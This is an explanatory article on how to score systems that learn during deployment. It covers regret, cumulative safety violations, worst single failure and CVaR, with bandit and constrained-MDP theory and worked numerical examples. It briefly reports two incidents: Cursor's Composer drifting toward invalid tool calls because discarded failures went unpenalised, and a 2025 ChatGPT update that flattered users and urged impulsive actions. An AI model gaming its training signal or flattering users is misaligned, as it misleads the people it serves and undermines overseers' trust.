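# Judging Learning Systems by Regret, Violations or Worst Single Failure

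## Four ways to score a system that learns in deployment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behavior to make good results more common. Most of this learning happens before release, in simulators or on stored data, where a mistake wastes little more than computing time. Some systems keep learning after release, when their mistakes affect listeners, patients, programmers or machinery. Anyone who runs or approves such a system needs a way to turn a long record of better and worse results into a number that can be used to compare learners.

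Researchers usually score a system that learns in deployment in one of four ways. Regret is the learner's total shortfall against some better way of acting. Cumulative violation is the total amount by which harm exceeded a set limit. The worst single failure is the largest harm on any one occasion. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm over a set share of occasions with the most harm, such as the worst 5%. These measures can rank two learners in opposite orders, even when all are computed correctly from the same records.

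### Acting, observing, updating

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in a form that much of the theory shares. Deployment consists of T episodes, each of which is one unit of use, such as a drive, a treatment or a conversation. At the start of each episode, the learner picks a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. At each step, the learner acts, observes the action's reward and cost, and moves to a new situation. It then uses what it has observed to choose the policy for the next episode.

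Reward measures whatever the operator wants more of, while harm is the loss that somebody suffers in an episode. They are separate quantities unless someone deliberately merges them. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* describes a recommender that suggests only songs a listener already loves. Immediate listening goes up, so the reward does too, but the listener discovers less music and ends up less satisfied.

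The learner sees only the result of the action it took, so it has to try other actions to find out whether they are better. Theorists call it exploration when the learner tries an action to gain information even though another currently looks best. Exploration is why a learner may do more harm than a fixed system of the same quality.

Spotify's home page is a mild example, because the worst it is likely to do in one episode is waste a little of someone's attention. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri et al., 2025) describes a system that uses facts about the user, the device and the time of day to pick a mix of music and podcasts. The reward is 1 if the user plays anything from the page and 0 otherwise. In 1.5% of cases the system draws the mix at random. The developers got better results by drawing from a band around each user's past listening than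 by drawing uniformly from all mixes, which often gave people pages far from their tastes and led to more bad outcomes. The system has been live since March 2025.

The stakes are higher in medicine. REMAP-CAP is a long-running hospital trial of treatments for respiratory infections, with 16,519 patients and 240 active sites. According to REMAP-CAP's *What is an adaptive clinical trial?*, the trial uses data from patients already enrolled to raise the odds that later ones receive treatments more likely to help. A patient who joins early may do worse on a treatment that turns out to be inferior, while later patients benefit from what the trial learned. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth intervention* (2025) describes a lower-stakes trial, aimed at cutting salt intake among people with high blood pressure. A learning algorithm decided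 when a reminder was likely to get a participant to open the app, and the harm to avoid was sending too many useless reminders.

Large language models mostly do not learn this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that fix its behavior), test it and release it, and it learns nothing from users until the next version. The code editor Cursor is an exception. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they retrain it on what users accept and reject. In their worked example, a suggestion gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing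 gets 0. The reward therefore already includes the harm of interrupting the user, and three rejected suggestions cancel out one accepted suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward of a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so making a suggestion is better than showing nothing only when p exceeds 0.25.

Cursor does the same with its coding agent, Composer, and can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through test suites. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that their pipeline at first discarded every example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Training then pushed the model toward invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, because the discarded failures never earned a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting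 invalid calls as failures. Missing data would cause a similar problem for all four criteria, because none of them can count a harm that isn't recorded.

A system can also learn without changing its weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes memory and self-revised instructions as the part of continual learning that is already arriving, and routine weight updates as the harder step. The Oxford Martin group counts only weight changes as learning. That is reasonable for its purpose of judging whether a safety evaluation still describes the model, because a bad document can be deleted, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad habit from the weights. The distinction matters less for scoring harm, because a stored note that changes what the system does tomorrow has changed its policy.

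Learning doesn't have to be continuous either. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) notes that policies in mobile health commonly change in batches. Cursor's models do too. The policy is fixed between updates, so a flaw in it can recur in every episode until the next update.

All four criteria score the system's whole record, including its early mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) rejects judging only the final policy in high-stakes uses, because a good final policy is worth little if the learner did irreparable damage while learning it.

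### The four formulas

Write $h_t$ for the harm in episode $t$ and $r_t$ for the reward.

Regret adds up the gaps between the reward of a comparator, $r_t^\star$, and the learner's own:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^\star-r_t).$$

A learner's regret depends on the comparator, the policy it is measured against. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, use the best possible policy. When constraints follow a fixed distribution, Stradi and colleagues use the best policy that satisfies them on average. Plaut and colleagues use a mentor, a trusted supervisor who may not be optimal but whom the learner can ask what to do. The same learner can have no regret against a mediocre mentor but a lot against the optimal policy. Theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per episode goes to zero.

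Cumulative violation needs a tolerance $b$, the harm per episode that the operator is prepared to accept, and adds up whatever exceeds it:

$$V_T^{+}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(h_t-b,\,0).$$

This is the strong form. The weak form sums $h_t-b$ without the maximum, so very safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

The worst single failure is the largest entry in the record:

$$M_T=\max_{t}h_t.$$

For CVaR at level α, sort the harms from largest to smallest, call them $h_{(1)},h_{(2)}$ and so on, and average the worst share α of them. When αT is a whole number this is

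$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha T}h_{(i)}.$$

### One record, scored every way

Two learners each have a record of 1,000 episodes. Learner A does harm of 1 in each of 100 episodes and none in the other 900. Learner B does harm of 60 in a single episode and none in the other 999. For this example, reward is minus harm and the comparator for regret is a policy that would have done no harm, so regret equals total harm. The tolerance is 0.5 per episode.

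| Score | Learner A | Learner B | Worse learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret (total harm) | 100 | 60 | A |
| Number of violations | 100 | 1 | A |
| Total excess over the tolerance | 50 | 59.5 | B |
| Worst single failure | 1 | 60 | B |
| CVaR, worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 6 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | 1 | 0.6 | A |

Counting violations and adding up their sizes give opposite answers, though people call both "violations". Under the weak form, neither learner has violated anything, because the tolerance over 1,000 episodes adds up to 500, and A ends 400 below that total and B 440 below it.

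The two CVaR rows differ only in α. The worst 1% is ten episodes, and B's one disaster averaged over ten gives 6. The worst 10% is a hundred episodes, over which the same disaster averages 0.6, while A has a harm of 1 in each. The order flips at 6%, where both learners score exactly 1, so an analyst who picks α after seeing the data can decide which learner ranks better. At α = 0.1%, CVaR covers a single episode and equals the worst failure. At α = 100%, it is the plain average, 0.1 for A and 0.06 for B, which ranks them as regret does.

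The tolerance can also change which learner scores worse. For any $b$ below 1, A's total excess is 100(1 − b) and B's is 60 − b, and these are equal when b is about 0.40. A, which had many small accidents, scores worse under a stricter limit, while B, which had one large accident, scores worse under a looser one. Someone who lowers the tolerance out of caution can therefore end up favoring the learner that had the large accident.

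Which learner is really worse depends on what the numbers stand for, and above all on whether a harm of 60 is as bad as sixty harms of 1. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a doctor would want to tell rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects, but regret only gives their sum. Adding harms up seems fair if the 60 stands for sixty hours of lost work. But if it stands for a death and each 1 for an episode of nausea, the scale itself is doubtful, because it implies that sixty-one episodes of nausea would be worse than the death. Any sum is a poor measure of harm that no later good performance can repair, which Plaut and colleagues call a catastrophe.

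### Three choices inside every criterion

α and the tolerance are at least visible in the formulas. Three other choices usually are not, and two people who both report "cumulative violation" may have made them differently. They are the unit that receives a score, the way the units combine, and the randomness that the score averages away.

The unit can be a step, an episode, a whole run of the learner, or everything that all copies of a system do at once. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing a safety limit, which differ in the unit they use. Some cap the harm at each step, as a speed limit does, and the cap may vary from step to step. Others cap the total over the episode. Suppose that each harm of 1 in learner A's record built up over 100 steps of 0.01. A never comes close to violating a cap of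 0.5 per step, but it violates a cap of 0.5 per episode a hundred times. Using a larger unit can also reverse a ranking. B is far worse than A when judged by the worst single episode, 60 against 1, but A is worse when the unit is the whole run, 100 against 60.

Copies deserve more attention than they get, because every copy of a model can repeat the same mistake. By Jackson and colleagues' figures for Cursor Tab, rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If traffic is spread evenly over the day, a single version handles some 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The score for a repeated mistake therefore depends on whether we count conversations or updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that made the model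 flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The rollout finished on April 25 and the rollback began on April 28. (This was a discrete update of the usual kind, but the arithmetic is the same for a system that updates every few hours.) If we count conversations, the record looks like learner A's, with a very large number of mostly slight harms, but if we count updates, it looks like learner B's, with one bad decision that did a lot of harm in total. Counting updates seems closer to how the harm came about, since all those conversations shared one cause and one rollback ended them.

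The four criteria get their names from how they combine the units: a sum, a sum of positive parts, a maximum, or an average over the tail. A criterion can combine twice, first over the steps within an episode and then over episodes, and it can use a different method each time. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard model for learning under a safety budget. In its most popular form, as Wachi and colleagues present it, the learner maximizes expected reward while keeping the expected sum of costs within an episode under a threshold. This form doesn't specify how to combine episodes. One can add up the amounts by which episodes exceed the threshold, let episodes under the threshold offset those over it, or look only at the worst episode.

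The word "expected" in that description reflects the third choice, which is whether to average over chance. Results can vary by chance within an episode and between runs of the learner, and a score may average over either. Within an episode, Stradi and colleagues compute strong violation from the policy's expected cost, not from what actually happened. Suppose learner B followed one policy throughout, with a 1-in-1,000 chance per episode of doing harm of 60, and the harm happened once. Its expected harm per episode is 0.06, far below the tolerance of 0.5, so its strong violation is zero. Computed from the record of actual harm, it is 59.5. Now suppose instead that a faulty update gave B, for one episode, a policy that was certain to do harm of 60. Then both methods give 59.5. The expected version separates bad luck from a bad policy, which helps whoever has to fix the learner but not the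 person hurt, whose injury is the same in both cases. Some of the limits in the survey by Wachi and colleagues avoid this averaging by requiring costs to stay under the threshold with probability 1. A policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm of 60 does not meet that requirement.

Results also vary by chance between runs, because a learner that starts again from nothing will meet different people, try different things and learn different lessons. Dann and colleagues distinguish expected regret, the average over all possible runs, from high-probability regret, a bound that holds in all but a small fraction of them. Suppose a learner does no harm in 99 runs out of 100 and total harm of 6,000 in the other. Its expected total is 60, the same as learner B's, but a bound that has to hold in only 95% of runs can be zero. An operator who deploys this learner once will see total harm of either 0 or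 6,000.

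## Regret, and what a low average can hide

Algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret behave rather like a learner that causes no harm in 99 runs and a harm of 6,000 in the hundredth. The reason shows up in the simplest problem in which a system learns from its own choices.

A learner has K options, such as two treatments or five versions of a reminder, and picks one in each episode. Each option gives a random reward with a fixed mean that the learner does not know, and the learner sees only the reward of the option it picked. Theorists call this problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and call the options arms. An option's gap, written Δ, is how far its mean is below the best option's mean.

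### Regret against what?

Suppose a learner chooses between two options in each of 10,000 episodes, and each option pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The options are identical, so no choice can be a mistake. Whether the learner has any regret still depends on the comparator.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) separates plain regret from pseudo-regret. The comparator for plain regret is the option that turned out best on the rewards that actually came up. For pseudo-regret it is the option with the highest mean, and the mean of whatever the learner picked also replaces the learner's actual reward. If $N_i(T)$ is the number of times the learner picked option i, then pseudo-regret is

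$$R(T)=\sum_i \Delta_i\,N_i(T).$$

Both gaps are zero in the example, so pseudo-regret is zero whichever options the learner picks. Plain regret is still positive on average, because one option will have yielded more reward than the other by luck. Someone who had picked that option every time would have collected, on average, about 28 more than the learner, and this difference grows with √T. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) gives a similar case in which expected pseudo-regret is zero but every learner has expected regret of at least order √T.

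In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) use another version, which they call empirical regret. It still uses the best mean as the comparator but subtracts the rewards the learner actually received, so it equals pseudo-regret minus the learner's luck. In the example, it has a standard deviation of 50 and is negative in about half of all runs.

Most of the theory concerns pseudo-regret, so "regret" below means pseudo-regret unless otherwise noted. An operator cannot compute it from a deployment record because it depends on means that nobody knows.

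### Optimism, step by step

The standard way to keep regret low is to treat every option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed a simple algorithm of this kind, known as UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, sets it out in two steps. The learner first picks every option once. After that, in each episode t, it computes a score for every option and picks the highest:

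$$\text{score}_i=\bar X_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar X_i$ is the option's average reward so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has picked it. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the learner picks the option and grows slowly while it picks others.

Suppose that after 100 episodes option A has an average of 0.60 from 80 tries and option B has an average of 0.50 from 20 tries. In episode 101 the bonus is 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, so the learner picks B because its total is 1.18 and A's is 0.94. If the averages don't change, the learner picks B 29 times in a row. By then B's bonus has fallen far enough that A has the higher total again.

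The regret bound comes from limiting how often a worse option can be chosen. Assume that every average lies within one bonus of the true mean, which holds most of the time. The best option then scores at least its true mean, and a worse option scores at most its own true mean plus two bonuses. The worse option can therefore be chosen only while twice its bonus is at least Δ, the gap between the two true means, which limits it to about 8 ln T/Δ² tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 8 ln T/Δ. Cesa-Bianchi gives the full bound for K options as (8K/Δ) ln T + 5K, where Δ is now the smallest gap.

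With two options and a gap of 0.1, the regret bound is about 2,200 after a million episodes, whereas a learner that always picked the worse option would have a regret of 100,000. After 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 1,480, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1,000 by then.

The regret of any sensible algorithm must grow at least logarithmically. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985, and *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) restates the result for consistent algorithms. In any problem of a given class, a consistent algorithm picks each inferior option fewer times, on average, than any positive power of T. It must still pick each one at least about (ln T)/d times on average, where d, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one result from the option provides, on average, that it is not as good as the best one. For normally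 distributed rewards with variance 1, d is Δ²/2, so the least possible regret from an option is about (2/Δ) ln T. With a gap Δ of 0.1 and a million episodes, that is about 276.

The logarithm appears because giving up on an option too soon can do more harm in a longer deployment. A learner that will run for T episodes must keep its chance of permanently dropping the best option to about 1 in T, and reducing the chance of error that far takes a number of tries proportional to ln T.

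Logarithmic bounds divide by the gap, so they become useless when it is very small. *Online Learning* (2019) gives another bound for the same kind of algorithm, which avoids this division and grows like √(T ln T). The square root comes from gaps of about 1/√T, which are too small to detect reliably in T episodes. A learner facing such a gap may lose 1/√T in each episode, or √T in total. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) calculates that UCB1's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee by a factor of only √(ln T). According to its analysis, the logarithmic formula describes UCB1's regret accurately only when the gap is well above √(K ln T/T) standard deviations of the reward. For two options and a million episodes, that threshold is about 0.005 standard deviations.

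Regret that grows as √T or ln T counts as success because both rates are sublinear. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, linear regret rises a hundredfold, √T rises tenfold, and ln T rises by half.

### Mistakes that the learner can make good

UCB1 starts by picking every option once, before it knows anything about them. This is acceptable only if no single pick can do much harm. In bandit problems, theorists meet this condition by assuming that rewards stay within a known range, or at least that no option has an infinitely bad mean.

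Even when the range of rewards is known, the bound is much looser if that range is wide. The bound above applies to rewards between 0 and 1. If harm can reach 60 in the same units, an analyst has to divide everything by 60 before applying the bound, then multiply the resulting regret by 60. The division also shrinks the gap by a factor of 60, so the main term of the bound grows 3,600-fold.

If harm has no limit, a single episode can make expected regret infinite. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that sees an input in each episode and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the loss may grow without limit as inputs get less familiar. In their example, the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of the input from familiar ones and L is a constant. Extreme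 inputs are just common enough to make the average distance infinite. Any algorithm that always commits in the first episode then has infinite expected regret, whatever it learns afterward. Waiting for a fixed number of episodes or committing with a fixed probability doesn't help, so the learner has to consider how unfamiliar the input is before it acts.

A system that moves between situations can also get into one it can't leave. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an agent can achieve sublinear regret only if it can recover from its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues describe three common ways of assuming that it can recover.

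One approach is to reset the learner to a starting state at regular intervals. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats the reset as an action that the learner may take at any time, and uses a second regret score that adds 1 for every reset, so that escaping a mistake this way counts against the learner. A hospital trial has something like resets, because what happens to one patient usually doesn't affect the next. But a reset only restores the learner's position and doesn't undo the harm to a patient.

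Another option is to assume a communicating environment, in which the learner can get from every state to every other. A wrong turn then loses the learner only the time it takes to get back. Theorists measure this time by the environment's diameter, roughly the number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a lower bound on worst-case regret that grows with the square root of the product of the number of states, the number of actions, the diameter and the number of steps the learner takes. If the worst mistakes take 100 times as long to undo, this bound is ten times as high. Environments with a trap have no finite diameter, and a learner that can't tell in advance which action leads to the trap can't guarantee sublinear regret.

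The third way, which is easy to miss, is to change the comparator. Some definitions measure regret against a comparator that starts from whatever state the learner has already reached. If a warehouse robot falls down a stairwell on day 10 and lies there for the next 990 days, a comparator placed at the bottom of the same stairwell couldn't move either, so the robot has no regret from day 11 on. Against a comparator that started where the robot started, it loses a day's work every day. Plaut and colleagues object that the lenient definition counts such a learner as a success, so they give the learner and its mentor separate histories. Anyone who reads a claim of sublinear regret for a system in the physical world should check which comparator it uses.

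Sublinear regret is also a weak guarantee when the loss is the chance of a catastrophe. It brings the average chance per episode to zero, but, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out, the total chance need not go to zero.

### The runs that go badly wrong

Even when every mistake is small and recoverable, a learner's regret may be enormous in a few runs, and an algorithm that minimizes expected regret can't avoid this.

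Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimized if its expected regret matches the Lai-Robbins minimum exactly, including the constant in front of the logarithm. Two well-known algorithms qualify. KL-UCB is a refined relative of UCB1, and for bell-curve rewards with variance 1 its score is the UCB1 formula given above. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best. For every optimized algorithm, and for most continuous reward distributions, they prove that

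$$P(R(T)>x)\approx\frac{1}{x}$$

for all x between any small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ has a loose meaning here: the logarithms of the two sides agree in the limit, which leaves constant and logarithmic factors open.

Take the earlier case of a gap of 0.1 and a million episodes, where the lowest possible expected regret is 276. A learner that spends nearly the whole run on the worse option loses nearly 100,000. By the formula, this happens with a probability of very roughly one in a million, so such runs add about 0.1 to the expected regret, too little to notice in a total of 276. The tail is also practically as heavy as it can be. If expected regret is of order ln T, a loss proportional to T can't have a probability above order ln T/T, and optimized algorithms nearly reach that limit.

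A one-in-T chance may be negligible for a single learner, but an app that adapts to each user separately runs one learner per user. With a million users and 1,000 episodes each, the same rough formula suggests that about a thousand users would spend most of their time with the worse option.

The usual cause is bad luck the first few times the learner tries the best option. The learner concludes that the option is poor and seldom picks it again, so the evidence that would correct the mistake arrives very slowly. Overrating a poor option corrects itself, because the learner keeps picking that option and seeing its results. To keep overrating it for the whole run, the learner would need a number of lucky results proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T.

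Fan and Glynn prove the result with a change of measure, a technique that compares the real world with an imagined one. In the real world, option A is better than option B. The imagined world is identical except that A's mean is lower than B's. An optimized algorithm in the imagined world correctly gives up on A after a number of tries proportional to ln T and spends nearly all its episodes on B. The algorithm can tell the two worlds apart only by A's results. So if A in the real world happens to produce a short series of results typical of the imagined one, the algorithm wrongly gives up on A. The probability of this falls exponentially with the length of the series, but that length is only proportional to ln T, so the probability falls only as a power of T.

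The power of $T$ depends on how bad the imagined A is. For bell-curve rewards with variance 1 and a true gap of 0.1, the probability is about $T^{-4}$ if the imagined A is 0.1 worse than B, and about $T^{-1.21}$ if it is 1 worse. An efficient learner drops a very bad option after only a few results, so the exponent approaches −1 as the imagined A gets worse. Simulations with two options of this kind gave exponents close to the predicted ones over fairly short runs.

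Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with very large regret, the average rewards of the inferior options are close to their true means. An operator who checks how the option in use is doing will therefore find nothing unusual. The mistake is in an old estimate of another option that the learner has almost stopped trying.

For yes-or-no rewards, the tail of KL-UCB is somewhat lighter than an exponent of −1 implies. When the best option succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 68%, the exponent is −1.41. It is −1.13 when the next best succeeds 76% of the time, and it approaches −1 as the gap between the two options shrinks.

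If large losses matter more than in proportion to their size, optimized algorithms are much worse than their expected regret suggests. For any power p above 1, the expected value of $R(T)^p$ grows roughly at least as fast as $T^{p-1}$, because a loss of order T with probability 1/T contributes $T^p/T$. Mean squared regret therefore grows about as fast as T. This growth is not visible in a typical run. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the limit theorem that Fan and Glynn quote gives a typical regret of 276 with a standard deviation of about 105, and both figures grow only slowly as the deployment gets longer.

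All this assumes that the algorithm's model of the rewards is right. Suppose its designer expects bell-curve rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². Fan and Glynn show that KL-UCB's tail exponent is then −σ²/σ₀². If the true variance is even slightly larger than expected, the tail is so heavy that expected regret grows as a power of T, and the logarithmic guarantee no longer holds. Expected regret grows about as fast as √T at twice the expected variance, and about as fast as $T^{3/4}$ at four times.

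Results that cluster in time do similar damage, even when the assumed variance is right. If successive rewards from the same option have a correlation of 0.5, the tail exponent is no better than −1/3 and expected regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{2/3}$. With yes-or-no rewards, if the best option succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success but only 50% after a failure, it still averages 80%, but the earlier exponent of −1.41 becomes −0.61. Such clustering seems likely in deployment, where one difficult user or one bad flu week can affect many episodes in a row, so the misspecified case is probably the one to plan for.

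### The price of a lighter tail

Exploring more makes very large regret less likely. Fan and Glynn change KL-UCB so that the learner needs 1 + b times as many tries before it gives up on an option. The probability of regret above x then falls at least about as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$, but expected regret also rises by a factor of 1 + b. They prove that no algorithm can achieve this tail on every problem in the class with a smaller increase in expected regret.

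With b = 1, expected regret in the running example doubles from 276 to 552, while the chance of losing most of the run drops from around one in a million to around one in a trillion. The extra exploration also protects against a wrong model, because expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one. But at a gap of 0.1, doubling the regret means about 5,500 people get the worse option instead of 2,800.

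UCB1 already has this protection when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Such rewards have a variance of at most 1/4, but UCB1's bonus is large enough for a variance of 1. Putting these numbers into Fan and Glynn's formulas gives 1 + b = 4, so the tail of the regret distribution falls at least about as fast as $x^{-4}$. An engineer who replaces UCB1 with a better-tuned algorithm will see lower average regret in tests and may never find out that UCB1's extra exploration made very large regret less likely.

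Increasing exploration by a constant factor only changes the exponent. To make the probability of very large regret fall exponentially, a designer has to give up logarithmic regret. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022), by Simchi-Levi and two colleagues, established that every consistent algorithm has a heavy tail. Their later paper, *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, works out the trade-off between expected regret and tail risk. If expected regret on a fixed problem is allowed to grow as fast as $T^\beta$, for some β above 0, the lowest achievable probability of regret above x is about $e^{-T^\beta}$ when the algorithm is given T at the start and about $e^{-x^\beta}$ when it isn't, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

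With β = 1/2, a million episodes and x = 10,000, the exponents are −1,000 and −100. Both probabilities are negligible, but the difference means that, in practice, a trial with enrollment fixed in advance can have a lighter tail than a product with no end date, even if both have the same expected regret.

The more recent results extend this picture to less tidy conditions, and it matters how much of each guarantee survives at realistic sizes.

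Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, drop the assumption that rewards follow a known family of distributions such as the bell curve. They extend a KL-UCB-type algorithm to a broad range of rewards, show that its expected regret is still the lowest possible, and give an upper bound on the regret's tail. For rewards with finitely many values, this bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly. They also show that two common classes of rewards, those within a known range and those with a known limit on a moment such as the mean square, lack the property that forces an exponent of exactly −1, so the 1/x law doesn't automatically hold for every kind of reward. The general lower bound still applies, and it can be just as heavy in hard cases. Their example of a bad run is a clinical trial that gives many patients an inferior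 treatment.

*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) gives an algorithm for when the designer doesn't know how large or how variable the rewards are. It addresses the cause of bad runs by picking the least-tried option, however poor it looks, whenever some option has had fewer than g(t) tries by episode t. Otherwise it picks the option with the highest score, computed from the observed results alone. The schedule g has to grow faster than ln t, but only slightly. Expected regret is then at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant that depends on the problem, and the tail beyond the forced exploration falls faster than any power of x.

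The protection this gives depends heavily on the gap Δ. Take g(t) = (ln t)², which forces 191 tries of each option in a million episodes. For two options with bell-curve rewards of variance 1, their formula puts the chance of regret proportional to T at about $e^{-\Delta^2 g(T)/2}$. With a gap of 0.5, this is about 4 in 100 billion, far better than one in a million. With a gap of 0.1, it is about 0.39, which is little protection, because 191 noisy results can't reliably reveal such a small difference. The guarantee still holds, but only in the limit, and the constant in the expected-regret bound may be very large.

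*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) moves from single choices to episodes with many steps. Its main algorithm is a version of UCBVI, which applies optimism to planning. The learner counts where each action has led in each state and uses the counts to estimate the odds of each outcome. It then plans backward from the last step of the episode, adding a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried. The bonus grows with a power of T, while standard bonuses grow only with the logarithm of T, so the learner keeps exploring in late episodes. The probability of regret above x then falls like the tail of a bell curve up to some threshold and more slowly beyond it, though still exponentially in a power of x. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the trade-off between lower expected regret and a longer stretch of bell-curve decay.

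This is the first result of its kind for reinforcement learning, and its constants are too large for practical use. The bound starts to fall only above the level

$$\frac{128\,H^3SA\,(0.5\,S\ln 2+\mu T^{\alpha})}{\text{gap}},$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and μ is a further setting. Consider a toy problem with 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and a gap of 0.1, and set α = 1/2 and μ = 1. After a million episodes this level is about 100 billion, while the largest regret possible is 10 million. The bound would begin to exclude anything after about 100 trillion episodes. An operator can take from it that larger bonuses lighten the tail, but no figure to put in a safety case.

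### A bad run is not a bad episode

These tail results concern the total over a run. In a typical bad run, the learner gets stuck on the worse of two ordinary options, so a million people each do slightly worse than they could have, and no single episode stands out. A bad episode, by contrast, is one very large harm, and a learner can cause many of them and still have zero regret.

Suppose option A is the earlier policy, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing harm of 60, or 0.06 on average, and option B does harm of 0.1 every time. If reward is minus harm, A has the higher average reward. A learner that always picks A therefore has zero regret in every run, which is the lightest possible regret tail, but over a million episodes it does harm of 60 about a thousand times. Over the same number of episodes, a learner that always picks B has a regret of 40,000 but never does harm above 0.1.

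Empirical regret includes the actual harms, but limiting it doesn't rule out a large single harm either. If total regret stays below 276, almost all of it may still come from one episode, and a single harm can exceed 276 if better-than-average results in other episodes offset the excess.

A bad episode can cause a bad run. In Liaw and Plaut's example, the first commitment is a single action with an infinite expected loss, and no later learning can bring the total back down. Results about regret tails exclude such cases by assuming that rewards are bounded, or at least that extreme rewards are very rare.

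Khodadadian and Moharrami contrast their work with research on CVaR and similar objectives, which changes the definition of a good policy. Work on regret tails keeps the definition and is about how reliably the learner finds the policy with the best average. In the example with harms of 60, a lighter regret tail would only make the learner settle on A more reliably.

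## Cumulative violations of a safety limit

Regret counts harm as lost reward, so enough reward can offset any amount of harm. A safety limit applies to harm separately from reward. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the limit caps the expected harm in an episode.

Each episode has H steps, and each step brings a reward and a harm between 0 and 1. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, C(π) for its expected total harm, and b for the budget. The best safe policy solves

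$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le b,$$

and it serves as the comparator for regret. A CMDP can have several budgets at once, such as one for collisions and one for breaches of traffic rules. Most of the results below also assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that meets every budget with room to spare. Many of the guarantees get weaker as that room shrinks.

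### Weak and strong sums

With the expected harm of the policy in use, $C(\pi_t)$, in place of the harm that actually occurred, the weak and strong violations are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(C(\pi_t)-b\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(C(\pi_t)-b,\,0\big).$$

Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the learner alternates between a policy with expected harm of 0.7 and one with 0.3. The excesses alternate between +0.2 and −0.2. After 1,000 episodes the weak violation is 0, the same as for a learner that stayed at exactly 0.5. The strong violation is 100, because 500 episodes each exceeded the budget by 0.2.

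The weak sum is acceptable if staying under the limit at one time can make up for exceeding it at another. An advertiser who overspends on Monday can spend less on Tuesday and end the week on budget. But *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one.

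Regret has the same problem. A learner can earn more reward than the best safe policy, but only by going over budget. Those episodes lower its ordinary regret and can even make it negative. Strong regret counts only the episodes in which the learner earned less than the best safe policy, so unsafe gains can't offset losses in other episodes.

A bound on strong violation also limits how many episodes can be seriously unsafe. If the total is V, at most V/ε episodes can go over budget by ε or more. For example, if the total is √T and T is a million episodes, at most 10,000 episodes (1%) can go over by 0.1 or more. With a weak total of zero, half of all episodes could go over by that much.

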